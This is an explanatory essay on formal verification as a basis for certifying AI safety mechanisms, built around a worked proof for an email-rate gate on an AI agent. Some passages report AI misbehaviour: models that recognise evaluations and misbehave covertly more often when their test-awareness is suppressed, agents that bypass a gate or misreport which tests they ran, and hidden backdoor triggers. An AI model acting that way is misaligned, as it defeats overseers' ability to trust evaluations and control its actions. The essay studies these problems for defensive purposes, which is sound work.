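# Formal verifiability as a criterion for choosing and certifying AI safety mechanisms

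## What it means to prove a property of a system

Formal verification means proving, with reasoning a machine can check, that a system meets a precisely worded requirement. Chip designers do it routinely, and parts of aviation, rail and cryptography depend on it. Some researchers argue that AI developers should do the same, and that standards and certification bodies should favour safety mechanisms whose properties a machine can prove. Here, a safety mechanism is any part of an AI system meant to prevent harm, including the trained model's own behaviour, a filter on its output, a gate that controls its permissions, a backup controller or a limit in the hardware. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that above some threshold of risk, developers should have to show a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that testing alone cannot supply one.

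A proof of this sort combines a model of the system, a formal specification, and a machine-checked argument that the model meets the specification for every input the specification covers. The model describes mathematically the states the system can be in and the steps it can take between them. The specification defines what the system must or must not do, in a language with exact mathematical meaning.

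*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) divides the model into the system and its environment. A verifier takes both parts and the property, and outputs "yes" or "no". A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools provide a proof certificate with a "yes", which is a record of the proof that a small independent program can check.

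How much of the environment a proof must model depends on the property. A rule about a program's outputs requires very little. A rule about effects, such as "no one comes to harm", requires what Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its surroundings. In both cases the theorem is about models, and a proof cannot establish that they resemble the real system.

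### Three emails an hour

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its mail server and wants it to send at most three emails an hour unless a person has approved them. A small program, the gate, sits between the agent and the server.

The rule is ambiguous because "an hour" could mean a clock hour or any stretch of sixty minutes. A gate that resets its counter on the hour can release three emails at 1:59 and three more at 2:01, which satisfies the first reading but violates the second. Writing a formal specification forces the company to choose. Suppose it chooses the stricter reading, and let *n(u)* be the number of unapproved emails that the gate released in the sixty minutes up to moment *u*. The specification is that *n(u)* ≤ 3 for every *u*, and the emails at 1:59 and 2:01 are a counterexample showing that the resetting gate does not meet it.

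A better gate keeps a log of release times. Write *t* for the current time on its clock. The gate can take only these steps:

- The clock moves forward.
- The agent submits an email that a person has approved. The gate releases it and leaves the log alone.
- The agent submits an unapproved email, and the log shows two or fewer releases in the past sixty minutes. The gate releases the email and writes *t* in the log.
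- The agent submits an unapproved email, and the log shows three or more. The gate refuses.

The company wants the rule to be an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the gate can ever reach. The agent may run for years and submit requests in any order, so nobody can check the possible histories one by one. Instead, the company can use induction, proving that the starting state satisfies the rule and that every step from a state satisfying the rule leads to another that does. *täkōFormal* (2026), a work on verifying computer memory hardware, explains that this method covers infinite runs while reasoning about a single transition at a time.

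The induction fails on the email rule as it stands. Suppose three emails went out in the past hour but the log is empty. The rule holds, since it allows three. On the next request, the gate checks the empty log and releases a fourth email, which breaks the rule. The real gate never reaches this state, but the induction step has to work from *every* state that satisfies the rule, including this one. *Safety Verification of Declarative Smart Contracts* (2022) describes the same problem in programs that run on blockchains, where a rule can be true in all reachable states and still fail the induction step.

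The proof succeeds with a stronger property, an inductive invariant, which here has three clauses: *n(u)* ≤ 3 for every *u* up to *t*; the log contains the time of every unapproved release; and no entry in the log is later than *t*.

At the start the gate has sent nothing, so all three clauses hold. When the clock moves forward from *t*, no release is later than *t*, so any sixty-minute window ending after *t* contains only releases that were also in the window ending at *t*, and there were at most three of those. Sending an approved email or refusing an email changes neither the log nor the count. When the gate releases an unapproved email at time *t*, the log beforehand contained at most two recent releases. Because the log is complete, the true count was also at most two, and it is now at most three. The other clauses still hold because earlier windows do not contain the new email and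 the gate has logged it at time *t*. The rule therefore holds after any number of steps.

The argument does not depend on how the agent works, so it applies whether the agent is a language model, a human or a random number generator. This is much of the appeal of proving properties of gates.

The proof also relies on assumptions about the clock and the operating system. The clock must keep time and never run backwards. If someone sets it back an hour, the recent log entries have future timestamps, so the gate counts no emails in the current window and releases three more. The operating system must keep the log intact and run the gate's code correctly. It must also release each email and log it as one step, because a crash between the two would leave a sent email unlogged, which is the case that made the first attempt at induction fail.

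In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) address that last problem with what is probably the published system most similar to the email gate. It checks each action an agent proposes against rules that can include time windows. It records a reservation before the action runs, and if the outcome is unknown, the reservation stands and any quota it used stays counted. They prove that the checking program allows only what the written policy allows, under the stated conditions that the program's information about the outside world is accurate and that every action that matters passes through it.

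That second condition is the main concern with the email gate. An agent that can run its own scripts may be able to connect directly to the mail server, which would leave the theorem about the gate true but useless. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) address this in *Tether*, a Google DeepMind system that monitors what a command does to files and network connections, since the text of the command may not reveal it. They trust several components without proof, including the core of the operating system, the layer that traces commands, the network proxy, the compiler and the program that checks the proofs. Every proof has a verification boundary, which separates what has been proved from what is only trusted.

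The proof also assumes that an "approved" mark means a person approved this email. Sankar and colleagues tie each approval to one exact action and let the agent use it once, but their proof does not cover how free-form conversation is converted into a record of consent.

A proof that a gate enforces a rule does not cover anything the rule leaves out. A gate that limits an agent to three emails an hour can still let it leak a password, or send one email to five thousand addresses, since that counts as one email. *NOMOS* (2026), another design for this kind of gate, explicitly excludes policies about what an agent may *say*, because the gate governs actions and does not judge text.

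### Why a sceptic can check the proof

The verifier is itself a program, so its answers need some scrutiny. A verifier is *sound* if whatever it declares proved is true of the model it examined. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that answers "not proved" to everything is sound but useless. For safety, though, unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness because it produces false assurance, while incompleteness wastes time and leads to good designs being rejected.

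Completeness is often impossible anyway. In most interesting settings, according to *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020), no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable inductive invariant exists. Tools therefore guess candidates and check them, or a person supplies the missing clause, as happened with the log above. Designers of monitors similarly accept some false alarms for the sake of caution. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Sistla and colleagues treat the second file as containing data from the first, whether or not it does. As a result, their monitor blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another.

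Finding a proof may take a long search or real ingenuity, but checking one is routine. The checker reads the steps in order and confirms that each is an axiom, a stated assumption, or a consequence of earlier steps under a fixed rule. The two jobs can therefore go to parties who do not trust each other. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, notes that someone who absolutely distrusts the supplied proof can write the checker. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the untrusted party is the AI agent itself. It must attach to every action a proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract, and a small checker runs the action only if the proof passes. If the action would break the contract, the statement to be proved is false, so a sound checker will reject any proof the agent offers, even if the agent has been hijacked or works for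 a competitor.

For the email gate, a vendor could hand over the gate's model and a proof certificate, and an inspector could check the proof with a checker of their own choosing. The inspector would not need to rely on the vendor's honesty, with one large exception. The vendor might have proved a looser limit than the one required, such as three thousand emails an hour. The manual for Lean, the programming language and proof checker behind several of these systems, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. For proofs from untrusted sources, it recommends that the recipient first write the theorem statement in a trusted environment, then use a tool to confirm that the submitted proof establishes that exact statement. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

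The checker can fail as well. The notes for Lean's 28 July release (Lean, 2026) disclosed a soundness bug in its kernel, the small core that checks every proof. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Adding a second checker helps less than one might hope. One written independently in another language did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the kernel bug's discoverer showed that a single proof could exploit both at once.

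### Verified and verifiable

"Verified" describes one version of one system. If the company changes the gate to handle two requests at once, the old proof no longer applies, because two requests could each read a log with two entries before either writes a third. A design is "verifiable" to the degree that someone can find and check a proof with acceptable effort, whether or not anyone has done so. The email gate would have been verifiable even if nobody had written the induction above. A determined team can also prove a property of an awkward design, but with so much effort that it will not repeat the work for the next release.

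If the company drops the gate and instead instructs the model to send no more than three emails an hour, the rule and its formal specification stay the same, but the mechanism is now a trained neural network. *Verification of neural networks*, from the French research institute CEA-List, attributes the difficulty of verifying such networks to how people build them, as long series of very large algebraic calculations with no obvious link to the result, usually written in Python, which is very hard to analyse. Researchers do prove some properties of networks directly, but these are mostly narrow properties of small networks. The induction for the email gate was short because the gate had only four kinds of step and a single list, and a large network has no comparably simple structure on which to base a proof.

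The effort needed to repeat a proof matters as much as the effort needed for the first one. Sankar and colleagues have Lean check all their proofs each time it builds the policy, so building a new version also re-verifies it and adds no proof search while the agent runs.

### Methods that resemble proof

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and observing the results. It runs the real code on real hardware, so it can catch a faulty clock that a proof assumed was working. But the resetting gate will pass every test in a suite that never sends emails on both sides of the hour. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

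Statistical certification uses samples to infer a bound on the probability of failure. The bound holds with a stated confidence for the distribution the samples came from. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but the confidence in that conclusion is only about 63%, because if failures are independent and the true rate is exactly one per million miles, the car would still have a clean run about 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes roughly three million clean miles. If other drivers start behaving more aggressively around such cars, the distribution changes and the inference may no longer hold.

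Proof can also be combined with statistics. Suppose one filter misses 1% of leaks and another misses 2%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.02% of leaks. If they tend to miss the same leaks, the figure can be as high as 1%, which is fifty times higher. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes upper bounds on the chance of a policy violation that hold whatever the correlations. The bound is a theorem, but the error rates used to compute it usually come from measurement.

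Interpretability researchers study what the parts of a trained network compute. They may find a component that seems to track how many emails the model has sent. That would be possibly very strong evidence about how the model works, but it would not show that the model stays within its email limit on every input.

In arms control, "verification" means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) quotes a proposed treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and verify compliance by tracking chips and their use. In the treaty, "verifiability" means whether inspectors could detect cheating, not whether a theorem can be proved.

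### What a standard can do with a proof

A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements for a class of products. A certification body checks whether a particular product complies with the standard and, if it does, issues a certificate. This certificate records an official's decision and is unrelated to a proof certificate. Some standards are voluntary, but others become obligatory in practice because a law refers to them or large buyers insist on them.

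A standard can *require* proof, for example by denying an agent access to a mail server unless its gate comes with a machine-checked proof of the sending limit. This gives the strongest push towards verifiable designs, but it also excludes every design that nobody can yet prove anything about, including any that are safe.

A certification body can reward proof, for example with a higher rating or a lighter inspection when the product changes. Companies can still sell unproved designs, but at a disadvantage. How much this changes what companies build depends on the size of the reward and on whether the body can score verifiability sensibly.

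Or it can *accept* proof in place of other evidence, so the vendor submits the induction and skips some of the tests the standard would otherwise require. This is the least disruptive option, since companies that prefer testing can continue as before. But the choice of which tests to drop matters a great deal. A proof can replace a thousand runs that count emails with very little loss if the theorem already covers the count, but it can't replace the test that sets the clock back an hour, which is the only check on one of the theorem's assumptions.

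## The argument for preferring mechanisms that can be proved safe

Whether a standard should require, reward or merely accept proof depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Testing cannot give enough confidence about failures that are very rare, or about failures that an adversary is looking for.
2. People can write a formal specification of the property that matters.
3. Someone can prove that a useful mechanism meets that specification.
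4. The proof carries over to the deployed system.
5. Writing a preference for proof into a standard leads people to build better mechanisms.

Therefore, standards should favour provable designs.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 must all hold for the same property. Proving the three-email limit does little for a company mainly worried about leaked secrets. Premise 5 is a claim about how companies respond to rules, so no theorem can establish it. Premise 1 is the main reason to want a proof, since few people would pay for one if a month of testing gave the same assurance.

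### How much a clean test record shows

If a mechanism fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the mechanism would get through *n* trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

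For a system that runs continuously, reliability is measured over hours instead of trials. Designers of critical aircraft systems often aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of a thousand aircraft that just met this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. They also note that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a thousand hours without failing should give even odds that it fails within the next thousand.

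In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the obvious ways to speed up this testing. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to occur, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They also extrapolated from bugs that programmers had already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 over six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

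Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. This helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

Testing is more feasible for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about sixteen months of testing. Language models are arguably closer to this case than to a flight controller. At a cent per prompt, three billion prompts would cost thirty million dollars, although something would also have to judge the answers.

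AI test suites are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight suites of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A perfect score on the largest suite puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the harm rate, or about 1,400 harmful answers per million similar prompts. A model with a true harm rate of one in a thousand would give no harmful answers on a suite of 313 prompts 73% of the time.

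Testers can estimate the probability of a rare failure with fewer trials by breaking the failure into stages. Suppose an agent can leak data only by first finding a password, then opening an outside connection, then sending the file, and that each step happens one time in a thousand once the agent has taken the previous one. Testers can start the agent at each stage and estimate the three probabilities separately. Tens of thousands of trials could then support an estimate near one in a billion. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops a method of this kind for AI agents. The method depends on knowing the stages that every leak must pass through, and on starting the agent in states like those it would really reach.

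Unfamiliar kinds of failure are a harder problem, but statistical methods can help here too. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a procedure for limiting the chance of a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. So whether the first half of premise 1 holds depends partly on budget and ingenuity. But this procedure, like the rule of three, assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet in use.

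### When the tests are not a fair sample

That assumption fails when there is an adversary. With ordinary office traffic, the email gate that resets its counter on the hour might run for years before three emails happened to go out just before the hour and three more just after. An agent trying to send as many emails as possible would do this every hour. The failure rate measured on office traffic, though accurate for that traffic, would not apply to the agent.

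When an attacker is searching for a flaw, safety depends on whether one exists and how hard it is to find. Random testing gives little information about either. In the worst case, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, someone may have planted in a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know it. A proof covers every input in the specification, not just a sample, so it includes the inputs an attacker would choose.

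The system under test can also break the assumption if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Recognising a test can make the result wrong only if the model also changes its behaviour.

There is some evidence that models act more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, examined hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the most blatant hazards may both look like tests and prompt more caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that the scene was probably a test and that refusing might be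 correct, but carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, is stronger evidence because it directly changed the model's awareness of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. A larger sample would not correct this, because even three billion trials would only give a very precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

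### Getting by without proof

The natural reply is that people already rely on many technologies that nobody has proved safe. Drug companies test a medicine on perhaps a few thousand patients. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of one in a thousand. That would be alarming for a headache pill if there were no further evidence, but companies and regulators keep collecting reports of harm after the drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as a standard tool in this work.

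Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges to argue for quantitative guarantees. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the later failure rate was below 0.4% per decade. They credit the improvement to a deeper theory of engineering. The example also supports the reply, because engineers achieved the lower failure rate without machine-checked proofs.

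Software can also build up a good record. Before a large outage in January 1990, the Bell telephone network's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

Designers can also build systems in which no single program has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software had less than a one in ten thousand chance of failing each time the plant called on it. A plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate protections. An AI company could combine a filter, a permission gate and human review in the same way, and accept that each will sometimes fail, provided they do not all fail on the same inputs.

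This reply is convincing for most of the errors AI systems make. If a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, people notice, the company fixes it, and the damage is small. But people can learn from an incident only if they survive it, notice it, and fix the flaw before the next one. A failure that helps someone release a pathogen may leave little opportunity to learn. And because copies of a model share its flaws, an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others the same day.

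Premise 1 is therefore true for rare catastrophes and determined adversaries, and mostly false for the rest. Even where it is true, it shows only that testing is inadequate, and proof may be inadequate too. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Cheap computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment could be trusted.

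### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an architecture called guaranteed safe AI for meeting premises 2 to 4. It combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification according to the world model.

One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins. Before filling each order, the system must verify that the risk of harm is below a conservative bound. The AI that designs the sequences can remain a black box, because the guarantee concerns what it produces.

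"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee, without requiring proof that harm is impossible, so long as the true probability never exceeds the bound. The weakest guarantee it allows is an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computation. The paper ranks possible world models, specifications and verifiers on numbered scales, and plain testing is too low on the verifier scale to qualify.

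The authors do not assume that the world model will be perfect. Where people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can include a range of possible actions, and the specification must then hold for all of them. The architecture also allows for a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a simpler backup system that can bring things to a safe state. In a self-driving car, the backup has to keep driving for a while, since switching off the controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

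They also show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n* in the real world. If *ε* is 0.001, this bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. A guarantee about a single DNA order is therefore much easier to believe than one about an agent that acts for a year, and they suggest approving systems for limited periods and then verifying them again. Critics doubt that anyone can write adequate specifications or world models for open-ended harms.

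### The claim that there is no other path

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further and argues that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. In the plan it proposes, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof attached. Powerful hardware then runs only code that is proved to comply with agreed standards. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

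Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find the violation, and a malicious one will exploit it.

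A proof of safety can exist without anyone being able to find it. For a finite machine with an exact description, one could in principle check every state, and the record of those checks would be a proof. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. A system could be safe even if its shortest safety proof is too long to write down, so failing to find a proof does not show that the system is flawed.

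Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this. They accept that infrastructure could in theory be safe without anyone writing out the proof, but say that people would then have to act on evidence, which an adversary can fake. That worry is serious, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in their title. Proof may be the only way to get a guarantee, which is nearly true by definition, but other methods might still make AGI safe enough to control.

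*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who is unconvinced that provably safe AGI is feasible and notes that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. If provably safe AGI is infeasible, and Tegmark and Omohundro are right that controllable AGI requires provable safety, then nobody can build a controllable AGI.

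### What a regulator gains

The case for proof rests only partly on premise 1. Suppose a company applies for approval with 100,000 clean test results. The regulator has to ask who chose the tests, whether the test equipment worked, and whether the company ran the suite five times and submitted the best run. It can repeat the tests, but this costs money, and the company knows its system far better than any inspector.

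With a proof certificate, the regulator can avoid these questions by running its own checker, as the inspector of the email gate could, without trusting the developer. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof system that is only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The regulator still has to judge the theorem and its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this an advantage, because outsiders can challenge assumptions that a developer has had to write down. They also suggest that rival countries could use such certificates to check each other's compliance, as parties to nuclear treaties do with inspections.

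Testing is also expensive, because a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that once good specifications and verification tools exist, checking the next system against them will be much cheaper. Developers would then have less reason to skimp on checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug approval, where a company must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that its product meets safety standards. Both put the burden of proof on the developer, but the comparison is weak on the kind of proof required, because drug companies submit clinical trials, the sort of statistical evidence that is inadequate under premise 1.

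### Requiring proof and preferring it

In its strong form, the conclusion that standards should "favour" provable designs means that a standard rejects any mechanism without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want this for all sufficiently powerful hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues support a weaker form. They would demand guarantees only above some threshold of risk, they accept bounds on probability, and they want testing to continue as one of several methods.

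The strong form of the argument holds only if premises 2 to 4 are true of every kind of mechanism the standard covers, and if little is lost by excluding mechanisms that can't be proved safe. Suppose a company adds a learned filter that reads outgoing emails and catches most leaked passwords. Nobody can prove that the filter catches them all, so a strict standard would reject it. The company would be left with a gate that provably limits how many leaks go out per hour.

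Under the weak form, when two designs are otherwise about equally good, a standard should prefer the one that people can prove things about. This requires premises 2 to 4 to hold only for some mechanisms, and the company can keep its filter. It also fits what safety engineers have long advised. In *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper on life-critical computers, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is tractable only if designers build the system in a way that suits it. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommended favouring designs that make better evidence possible, with both statistical testing and formal proof in mind. If this is right, the preference has to influence a company before it chooses a design, because it may be too late to make a finished product provable once it reaches the certification body.

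The difficulty with the weak form is the phrase "otherwise about equally good". A provable gate may block more legitimate work than a learned one, cost more to build, or cover fewer harms. Provability will hardly ever matter if a standard uses it only to break exact ties. If the standard instead prefers a provable design even when it is somewhat worse in other ways, someone has to decide how much worse is acceptable, and the higher they set that limit, the closer the standard comes to requiring proof.

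## Which safety properties can be written as a formal specification

Premise 2 is that people can formally specify the property that matters. Some properties take only one line to specify, but nobody has managed to specify others.

Most specifications for a program or neural network *f* have the same form, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives as "for every input *x*, if *P(x)* then *Q(f(x))*". *P* defines which inputs the specification covers, and *Q* is what must be true of their outputs. A counterexample is an input that satisfies *P* but whose output fails *Q*.

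The hard part is defining *P* and *Q* in terms of quantities such as pixel values or log timestamps. A certification body also needs the specification to be compact enough that people can read it and judge whether it is the right rule. The specification can't rely on a learned model to define its terms.

### Rules that fit on one line

Permission rules are the easiest to specify formally. The limit of three unapproved emails an hour involves only emails, approvals and times, and the gate has a record of each. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that nobody can log into without the correct credentials. The specification is that someone presented a valid credential for every open session. This would allow a thief to log in with a stolen password, but anyone who reads the specification can see that it does.

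Some rules about learned models are also short. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) include fairness among the properties that can be formalised. For a network that approves loans, one version requires the network to give the same answer to any two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as race. A network that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race could still meet this requirement.

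Air traffic controllers typically keep airliners at cruising altitude at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If *h(t)* is the horizontal distance between two aircraft in nautical miles at time *t*, and *v(t)* is the vertical distance in feet, the specification is that for every *t*, *h(t)* ≥ 5 or *v(t)* ≥ 1,000. This specification is short, but it describes the aircraft's positions, which a program can influence only by issuing commands. Whether those commands keep the aircraft apart depends on the wind, the engines and the other pilot, so proving that the program meets the specification requires a world model that includes them.

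Local robustness is the usual example for image classifiers, and it needs no world model. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it as giving the same label to an image and to slightly altered copies of it. For a particular image *x*₀ with pixel values from 0 to 1, the specification is that the classifier *f* gives the same label to *x*₀ and to every image *x* in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in *x*₀ by more than 0.01.

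A robustness specification is precise, but it doesn't require the label to be correct. If the network classifies a picture of a pedestrian as a lamp post, a robustness proof guarantees that it will classify every similar picture the same way.

It also covers only the neighbourhood of *x*₀, and requiring robustness around every image would not fix this. Any image can be turned into any other in a hundred steps that each change every pixel by at most 0.01, so if no step may change the label, the network must give every image the same label. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) states more generally that robustness over the whole input domain makes no sense for a classifier, because a classifier must have a decision boundary somewhere.

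In practice, engineers prove robustness around a sample of images, but almost all the data a car encounters on the road is outside that sample. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), which reports on one attempt at such a proof for a vehicle, acknowledges a lack of real guarantees for unseen data.

### Recognising a pedestrian

A carmaker wants to prove that its network *f* recognises pedestrians, meaning that for every image *x* that shows a pedestrian, *f(x)* = "pedestrian". The condition on the output is already formal, but the condition on the input needs a definition, in pixel values, of what it means to show a pedestrian.

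Suppose someone specifies that an image shows a person if it "contains an upright human shape with two legs". This excludes wheelchair users, a child bending down for a ball, and anyone whose legs are behind a parked car. It includes shop mannequins and an actor pictured in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Each repair adds an exception and still leaves "human shape" undefined.

The same gap appears in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Its sample safety rule is that the controller "always predicts a RIGHT turn if the input image indicates a RIGHT turn". The standard file format for such rules lets a designer set bounds on each input and output number, so someone first has to translate "indicates a RIGHT turn" into numerical bounds.

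The gap exists because people train classifiers for tasks they can't define precisely. Bollig remarks that writing down when a picture shows a dog is incredibly hard, and that anyone who could do it probably wouldn't need the network. A company trains a network on a million labelled pictures because the labels are the only definition it has, and they cover only those pictures. Replacing the network with ordinary code would not help, since the code would lack a specification for the same reason.

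By contrast, a specification is easy to write when the task's rule is known. Bollig describes a tiny network with untidy weights that returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to be estimating the larger number, so a specification could be "the output is within 0.1 of the larger input". Without understanding the weights, anyone can see that the network passes on the first two pairs and fails on the third.

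Systems trained for perception and language have no compact specification, but some other trained systems do. Sometimes an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a network that suggests proofs has an exact specification because a proof checker can check each suggestion. The neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, also had something definite to specify, because engineers trained them to compress a table of advice they had already computed.

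For classifiers, *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* recommends partial specifications, which set out conditions a correct network must meet without defining correctness. For example, a network that detects pedestrians should give the same answer for a picture and its mirror image. This condition is compact and worth checking, but a network that gives the same answer for every picture also meets it and is perfectly robust.

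### Harmful advice and deception

"Gives no harmful advice" is harder still to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on more than its text. "Take two aspirin" is fine for most adults and dangerous for someone on blood thinners. To define *Q*, the specification needs to cover who is reading, what they will do next and what would have happened to them otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues use this case, and say that a robust version would need a very detailed world model. They cite formal definitions of harm and causation, which help with the logic, but applying them to the aspirin advice still requires a model of what causes what.

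They also consider requiring that the AI never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful. This removes the need to model the reader's body, but it requires extracting beliefs from a network, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for a black box. Even if both problems were solved, people would disagree about edge cases, such as a blunt medical prognosis that may hurt someone but also leave them better off for hearing it.

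A first attempt at specifying that a model is not deceptive might say that, for every statement *s*, if the model asserts *s*, then it believes *s*. The definition of "asserts" has to exclude fiction, jokes and quotation. "Believes" refers to the network's internal state, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that the standard specification format can't express properties involving hidden neurons. One could train a second model to infer beliefs from those neurons, but the proof would then be about the second model's output rather than the first model's beliefs.

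A rule that forbids an AI system from asserting what it disbelieves would miss a lot of deception. A salesman who truthfully says that a car has had one owner, and doesn't mention that the owner was a driving school, has asserted nothing he disbelieves. To exclude this, the specification would need to cover what the listener comes to believe, which requires a model of the listener.

A narrow part of honesty can be specified. Suppose an agent has to report its actions as a list instead of in prose, and a gate keeps its own log of the actions that pass through it. The specification requires the report to contain exactly the actions in the log. This would catch an agent that claims to have run a test it never ran, provided the test would have gone through the gate. An agent could satisfy the specification and still lie about why it did something.

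### What people specify instead

When the real property is hard to define, people usually prove a related one instead. One option is a proxy, a measurable property that tends to go along with the real one. For example, a company might forbid its chatbot from recommending more than the maximum dose on a medicine's label. That rule is easy to write, given a table of doses, but the chatbot could follow it and still recommend a painkiller and a cold remedy that together contain more than the safe amount of paracetamol.

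This might be a rare accident in a system that isn't optimising against the rule. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal situations and stop tracking it once a system optimises against it (Goodhart's law). The better the AI is at planning, the more accurate the proxy has to be. This is a problem for premise 2, because people most want proofs about the most capable systems.

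A second network can also supply the definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this second network a specification network. Suppose *f* chooses the car's action and *g* is a network trained to spot pedestrians. The rule is then that for every image *x*, if *g(x)* = "pedestrian", then *f(x)* = "decelerate". This rule is exact, and a verifier can in principle prove that *f* satisfies it.

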